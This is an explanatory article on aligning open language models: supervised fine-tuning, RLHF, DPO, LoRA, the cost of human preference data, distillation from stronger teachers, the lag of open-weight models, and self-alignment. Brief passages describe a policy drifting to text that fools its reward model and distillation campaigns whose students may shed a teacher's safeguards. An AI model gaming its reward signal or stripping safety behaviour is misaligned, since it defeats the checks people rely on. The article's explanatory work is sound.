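# Aligning open language models with little supervision: access, reproducibility and the risks of release

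## What turns a language model into an assistant, and what did it cost before 2023?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it learns. A model that has had only this first training, called pretraining, is a *base model*. It produces plausible continuations of whatever text it receives, but it needs further training before it will reliably answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers in this field call that further training *alignment*, by which they mean making a model helpful, honest and harmless. Elsewhere, the word refers to the larger problem of making advanced AI share human goals.

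Before 2023, the established way to align a model required a company with its own base model and a team hired to write and rank answers. Since then, researchers outside the large laboratories have done a version of the same job on freely available models, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

### From continuing text to answering it

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced it as the new default on the company's service for developers and compared the two models on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. Jan Leike, who headed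 alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. On a web page, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises.

Size alone does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the whole training process, opens with an example from a newer base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained as an assistant, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

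*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the first step in turning a language model into an assistant, and it uses almost the same training method as before. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with the answers that somebody wants. A typical pair in Ahead of AI's *LLM Training* is the instruction "Write a limerick about a pelican" followed by such a limerick. After training on thousands of these pairs, the model is most likely to continue a request with an answer.

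*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on answers written by contractors. The training set held 12,725 prompts, most of them from the contractors and the rest from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' answers. The test favoured that version, since some of its training prompts also came from customers. The mix of tasks may also explain the gap. Academic collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

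### Learning from comparisons

SFT gives the model one good answer per prompt and no information about what makes another answer worse. It also requires people to write the answers, which is slow. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, that judging is much easier than writing, because someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. *Preference data* consists of such judgments. Each item is a prompt with two answers and a mark showing which one a person preferred. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six pairs.

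*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns those pairs into a training signal. It begins with a *reward model*, usually a copy of the SFT model whose output layer now gives a single number, a score for an answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices, on the assumption that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

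Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either. If one answer scores a point higher, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%.

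The reward model then stands in for the contractors. The SFT model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (OpenAI used one called proximal policy optimisation) changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

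The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score (written $\mathbb{E}$) over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ from the model in training. That model, $\pi_\theta$, has weights $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without the penalty, the model can start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

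Those scores are rough even in the best case. In a cross-check by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased than GPT-3, and it followed harmful instructions in most cases. When the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was considerably more toxic than GPT-3's.

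### Simpler training and smaller updates

RLHF is awkward to run. It involves training several models and generating fresh answers throughout. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published a way round this, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact best solution $\pi_r$, and rearranging the formula for that solution gives the reward in terms of the model:

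$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains no reward model:

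$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The symbols keep their meanings, except that $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs over which the loss is averaged. $\rho(y)$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. At the start, $\rho$ equals 1 for both answers, so the bracket after $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

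In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still gives simplicity and stability as its main attractions. DPO does not reduce the need for preference judgements, because a person or a model must still choose the better response in each pair.

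*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) addresses a different constraint, the memory that fine-tuning needs. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a correction to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number the trainer chooses, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

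An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67.1 million entries. At rank 16, the two added matrices have $16 \times (8{,}192 + 8{,}192) = 262{,}144$ entries in total, about 0.4% of the original. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with only some of the matrices adapted, the file saved for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning across the four model families they tried. Files this small are easy to share, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are publicly available.

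### What the people cost, and why their work stayed private

Computing was a small part of the cost of turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT took 4.9 and training the RLHF model took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. The share of computing used after pretraining has since grown in leading models. Lambert estimates that about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went to these later stages, and he expects the share to keep growing.

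The scarcer ingredient was supervision, meaning everything that tells a model in training what a good answer is. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A much-used figure for the result comes from Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, whose comparison table credits InstructGPT with 77,000 annotations. The number matches the sum of the prompts in OpenAI's three training sets:

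| Training stage | Prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Written answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Rankings of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | No labels; the reward model scored the answers |

The figure of 77,000 therefore overstates the human work in one way and understates it in another. Only about 46,000 of the prompts had human labels, but each ranking produced many comparisons, so there were roughly ten times as many preference pairs as ranked prompts. The figure is useful only as an order of magnitude, and the savings that later projects claim against it should be read with the same caution.

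The closest guide to the price in money is a more recent figure from Lambert, who puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. Delivery takes about six weeks, and much of the early data is unusable. Spending by the largest laboratories has risen since InstructGPT. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that the data supplier Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million the year before.

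Very little of this material reaches the public. According to Lambert, suppliers' default contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data. Companies also normally keep their instructions to contractors private. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, but Lambert reports that it later deleted them. Customers' prompts are hard to publish too, because OpenAI's notice to customers covered training future models but not publication. In 2023, Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* put the number of good open preference models at "maybe zero". As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose human preference data is fully public along with the methods used to collect it. The chipmaker Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of such data. Even published data is less useful for training other models, because preference data works best when its answers come from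 the model being trained or a closely related one.

Secrecy also hides whose judgement went into a model. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and their own, rather than to human values in general.

### Open weights without the supervision

Outsiders in 2022 thus lacked both the data and a good enough base model. Meta provided such a model in February 2023, when it released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, to the research community. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, and Meta trained the whole family only on publicly available data. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that the licence allowed only research use,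 which ruled out commercial products.

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, which is enough to run it, fine-tune it or attach a LoRA module. A *fully open* model also comes with its training data, code and recipe, so that others can check how it was made and try to reproduce it. Lambert describes OLMoE, from the Allen Institute for AI, as fully open. LLaMA was not fully open, and its research-only terms made it an imperfect example even of an open-weight model. It gave outside researchers a strong base model with no assistant training, and none of the human data that had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

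Projects that set out to fill this gap with *limited supervision* have taken three routes. The first trains the open model by SFT on answers from a stronger, already aligned teacher model, as Alpaca did with 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. The second uses only about a thousand carefully chosen answers of human quality. The third has the base model produce its own training answers under written principles, which is how Sun and colleagues made Dromedary with fewer than 300 lines of human writing. The routes differ in where the human judgement comes from. Sun and colleagues observe that a model that learns from an aligned teacher still depends indirectly on all the human labour that aligned the teacher.

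All three assume that a base model already has most of what an assistant needs. In 2022, OpenAI similarly described its own method as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to elicit by prompting. Lambert thinks this view is likely to hold for light training that specialises a model, but less likely for the heavy reinforcement learning used to train today's leading systems.

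## How does an open model learn from a stronger one, and does it catch up?

If a base model already has most of what an assistant needs, a developer only has to supply examples of the right behaviour, and a stronger model can write those in bulk. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called *distillation*. Papers from 2023 often call it *imitation*, especially when the teacher is a commercial model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

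Early projects reported student models that nearly matched their teachers, but a closer test in 2023 found that the students had mostly learned the teacher's style. Distillation has become much more effective since then, although the best open-weight models of 2026 still trail the best closed ones by some months.

### A base model that writes its own exercises

The method behind the first well-known student model began without a stronger teacher. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the base model GPT-3 generate tasks and answer them, then trained it on its answers. The human contribution was 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, which the researchers and their labmates wrote.

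In each round, a program drew eight instructions from a growing pool, six from the human seeds and two that GPT-3 had written earlier. Given these as examples, GPT-3 wrote new instructions. It then wrote a worked example for each one, in most cases starting with the input and then adding the output. That order worked poorly when the answer had to come from a short list of labels. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so almost every example had the same answer. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to fit it.

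To keep the pool varied, a filter admitted a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 against every existing one on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. The filter also removed tasks about images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not handle, and examples that gave different answers to the same input.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable answers, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 academic tasks that were new to the model. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8.

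Faulty answers could help because much of GPT-3's trouble was with the form of its answers. Before the training, it tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and run on past the end of an answer. A model can still learn what an answer looks like and where it should end from a wrong answer in the right format.

Two further experiments pointed towards distillation, because past a certain point better answers helped GPT-3 more than additional ones. On 252 new instructions of the kind ordinary users might give, the benefit of adding more data almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. But when Wang and colleagues kept the tasks and had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the answers, GPT-3 did 10% better after training on them.

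### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023, a few weeks after Meta released LLaMA, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford built on this with *Alpaca*. They gave the same 175 seed tasks to text-davinci-003, the stronger OpenAI model from the last experiment, which wrote 52,000 new instructions and their answers. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data with ordinary SFT.

The whole project cost less than $600, most of it for data. OpenAI charged under $500 for the 52,000 examples, or less than a cent each. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, which costs under $100 from most cloud providers.

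The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. It used the 252 instructions from *Self-Instruct*, each of which called for a single reply. They found that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

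LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed at the end of the month, from researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. The team collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so the training data cost nothing to generate. The questions came from real users, and many conversations ran to several turns. During training, the team counted only errors in predicting the chatbot's turns, so that the model would learn to answer people rather than write like them. The team also quadrupled the length of text the model could take in at once. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300.

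The announcement said Vicuna achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though a footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team had given several chatbots 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's scores totalled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, so Vicuna earned 92% of ChatGPT's total.

The ratio of two models' marks does not measure their relative ability. In the same exercise, LLaMA-13B, which had no assistant training, earned 513 marks against Vicuna's 694, or 74%. If a model that often fails to follow instructions can earn three quarters of Vicuna's marks, a score of 92% leaves room for a large difference in ability. GPT-4 also preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions, and LMSYS noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

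Neither project's price includes the cost of training the base model or the teacher. LMSYS lists 82,000 processor-hours for Meta's training of LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times the 24 processor-hours that Alpaca's fine-tuning took. These projects showed that fine-tuning was cheap for anyone who didn't have to pay for the earlier training.

### What the students had learned

Claims of near parity led many people in the technology industry to expect closed models to soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation at Berkeley in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained three base models on ChatGPT's answers, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They also varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads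 and writes.

Most of the training used a broad mixture of about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The questions varied widely, and a typical one shared very little wording with its closest match in the set.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, so the study's results so far supported the enthusiasts.

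However, Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation left the student no better than its base model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning across many subjects (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions), programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On some of these benchmarks, it made the student worse. More data did not help, and the crowd workers' ratings also levelled off quickly as the data grew.

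The students' style did keep getting closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training did the same 13% of the time, and the student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in 83% of cases, so the student had little left to learn about when to use lists. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors, and the prompts excluded coding questions because these workers could not judge them reliably. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it showed the same pattern of preferences.

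### Why a few narrow examples beat many broad ones

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students for single tasks, using only 6,000 examples for factual questions and 200,000 ChatGPT summaries for summarising. The scores below are the percentage of factual questions answered correctly and, for news summaries, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | Imitation data | Factual questions | News summaries |
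|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | n/a | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on the 6,000 targeted examples closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT on factual questions for the smaller student model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Training on the broad data, roughly 100,000 answers, widened the gap for both.

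The way the researchers made the 6,000 examples helps to explain this. According to the preprint *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, which its creators set aside for checking models. They repeatedly gave ChatGPT five of the ten pairs and asked for similar ones. The questions had to be in lower case and about the kinds of things that have Wikipedia pages, and the answers had to be only a few words long. The examples therefore matched the test in subject, wording and length.

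The 6,000 short answers probably trained LLaMA to answer trivia questions briefly and directly from what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it many of the tested facts. Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning in general as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. Format probably also explains part of the broad students' lower scores. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, and the researchers attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests.

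The summarisation results fit this account, because a model that summarises an article has the facts in front of it, so gaps in its knowledge matter less. The broad data did help here, and for the smaller student it did almost as well as the targeted data. The rise from 22.1 to 28.7 covers more than a third of the distance to ChatGPT, though Gudibande and colleagues describe it as only a slight improvement. Their finding is strongest for abilities that depend on what the model knows or can work out for itself, and weaker for tasks that mainly require it to follow instructions using the text provided.

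By contrast, the students improved steadily on both the benchmarks and the ratings as the base model grew from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times more text than the imitation data contained. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the open-model community would gain more from building better base models than from copying ChatGPT. They also repeated other researchers' warning that training a student to repeat facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

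The study had limits that turned out to matter. It used a base model's size as a stand-in for its quality. It tested only SFT on finished answers, collected in fairly simple ways. The researchers noted that a teacher might be more useful if it also guided reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning turned out to be easier to copy

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs, several built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives their scores on three benchmarks in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

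| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model with 7 billion active parameters (those used for each token) came within five percentage points of its teacher on MATH. Epoch AI estimates that matching the students' scores through pretraining alone would take at least hundreds of times more computing for MATH ("multiple orders of magnitude") and several times more for GPQA.

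This is an exception to the claim that imitation cannot pass on problem-solving, but the conditions had changed in ways that the 2023 study suggests would help. A reasoning model's outputs include its working, so the student sees how to reach an answer as well as what a good one looks like. The students also trained on far more data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needed around 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. The base models were newer, and the training concentrated on the kind of problem that the tests contain, which makes the R1 training data more like the 6,000 targeted examples than the broad ShareGPT mixture.

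The base model still mattered a great deal. From the largest student to the smallest, the MATH score fell by only about ten points, but the score on AIME, which is harder, fell by almost 44. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, the smallest student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work.

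### Letting the teacher grade the student

The methods described so far train a student on text it did not write, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. After a mistake in the middle of a long solution, it may face a situation its training text never covered. In a later approach, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it.

When the developer has the teacher's weights, the grading can be very fine. The teacher computes how probable it finds each token of the student's answer, and training makes small the quantity

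$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_T(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the same measure of difference that keeps a model near its starting point in RLHF, with the teacher $\pi_T$ replacing the frozen starting model. The penalty is large where the student $\pi_\theta$ often produces text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Ordinary distillation uses answers $y$ from the teacher, but this method uses the student's own answers, so it corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

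Gudibande and colleagues point out that commercial models do not usually provide these probabilities. A closed teacher can still score a student's answers, and the student can learn from the scores through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against written criteria, using it as a reward model. Anthropic does not report how much this improved DeepSeek's models.

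A student model still needs its own practice even when a stronger model grades its answers. Epoch AI, following Lambert, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. A developer that relies on distillation would still have to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

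Unlike Alpaca, the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from companies that pretrain their own base models at great expense and then release the weights, such as Moonshot and Z.ai in China. The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore reflects everything their makers do, including distillation.

Epoch AI's newest general estimate is that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model from January to late May 2026, measured on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

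Those two OpenAI releases were more than eight months apart, yet the average lag is four months, partly because Epoch AI defines catching up generously. Scores on the index are uncertain, so for each day it looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not *significantly* better than the best open one. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. GPT-5.5 arrived three days after Kimi K2.6 with a score of 158.2.

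Most other measurements put the lag between three and ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Its *Open-weight models* describes a test of spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture on which the lag was about seven months.

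Cybersecurity has received particular attention because of the potential for misuse. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

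The gap also changes with each release. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, put it at five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September. By 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures may all be too low, because leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and outsiders cannot test unreleased ones.

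### How much of the gap does distillation close?

The effects of distillation are hard to separate from those of everything else these companies do, and Epoch AI calls the evidence "patchy". Its estimate starts from the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If capability depended only on spending, such companies would probably be much further behind than they are.

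Two cases give a rough idea of how much training data and model size distillation might save, though neither converts neatly into savings in computing. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version of GPT-5, is probably several times smaller, yet people who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

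Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It can make up for a much larger gap in a narrow set of abilities. This fits Anthropic's account of what three Chinese companies sought from Claude, which counted more than 16 million exchanges, with prompts concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, enough that it could make a real difference to a model's later training. Anthropic goes further and attributes the companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to such copying, but it has a commercial and political interest in the question, and the number of exchanges does not measure their effect.

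The open-weight companies that stayed within months of the frontier did so by using much stronger base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and adding distillation. Their success does not revive the 2023 hope that imitation costing a few hundred dollars would keep open models level with closed ones. According to Epoch AI's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 36 times the computing that Meta used for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a successor to the LLaMA models behind Alpaca and Vicuna.

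### Is good conduct copied too?

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT also made student models less toxic, as might be expected if students pick up manner more easily than knowledge. They gave each model sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which can lead a model into abusive language, and scored the continuations automatically. The more imitation data a student had been trained on, the less toxic its output became, because it had learned to hold back as ChatGPT does. A developer with a good base model could therefore get some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without paying people to produce the data.

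In February 2026 Anthropic was much more pessimistic, writing that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This was a prediction, and Anthropic published no safety tests of those models.

The two statements are compatible, partly because they compare the student with different things. Gudibande and colleagues measured students against LLaMA, a base model with no safety training, while Anthropic had in mind the protections around Claude. A student could easily improve on LLaMA and still fall well short of Claude.

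They also concern different kinds of harm. The toxicity scorer detects offensive language, so polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon would pass. A student can learn to avoid insults without learning to recognise a dangerous request in technical language, and the first skill may do little to help with the second.

Training data also differ in how many refusals they contain. Conversations from ShareGPT cover whatever people happened to ask ChatGPT, including requests it refused. A company that sends Claude millions of coding prompts will receive very few refusals to help with weapons, and it can delete any it does receive. The main lesson of the 2023 study, that students improve on what their data cover and not much on anything else, applies here too.

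Companies also screen requests, watch for suspicious accounts and block users, and training on the teacher's answers does not reproduce these safeguards. The public demonstrations of Alpaca and Vicuna both used OpenAI's moderation filter, in addition to any restraint the models had learned. Taori and colleagues later took the Alpaca demonstration offline, partly because its content filters were inadequate. Anyone who downloads Vicuna's weights can run the model without a filter.

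The student model's developer chooses which of the teacher's behaviors to keep, and can ask the teacher for behavior it doesn't normally show. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

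## How can a model be aligned with fewer than 300 lines of human writing?

Distillation needs a teacher that is already aligned, and in May 2023 Sun and colleagues tried to do without one. In their method, SELF-ALIGN, a base model writes its own questions and answers them with a short list of rules in its prompt. The model then trains on those answers with the rules removed. This is *self-alignment*, in which a model learns from answers that it wrote or corrected itself by following written principles.

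A few pages of rules and examples can do much to align a model because the base model was already trained on a great deal of text in which helpful, careful people answer questions. Dromedary, the resulting assistant, picked harmless answers much more often than its base model. It still performed worse than Vicuna, a much smaller model distilled from ChatGPT. The count of 300 lines also leaves out a good deal of human help.

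### From 195 seeds to 258,878 answers

The first stage of SELF-ALIGN produces questions. Sun and colleagues gave the base model, LLaMA-65B, the 175 seed tasks from *Self-Instruct* and had it generate new prompts by the same method. They also wrote 20 seeds for questions that a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer or will probably get wrong. Each of these gives a type of question, a topic and an example, such as "knowledge of future events", "Election" and a question about who will win the presidency in 2028. LLaMA proposed new topics for each type, then wrote questions about them. Sun and colleagues call this step *red-teaming*, a term for deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail.

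In the second stage, LLaMA answers the questions. The prompt for each one begins with 16 principles and five worked examples, about 1,800 tokens in total. Some principles are broad, such as one to discourage illegal or harmful activity. Others concern the model's limits: it should admit a lack of knowledge (rule 7), it cannot provide real-time information (rule 9), and its knowledge ends in 2021 (rule 12).

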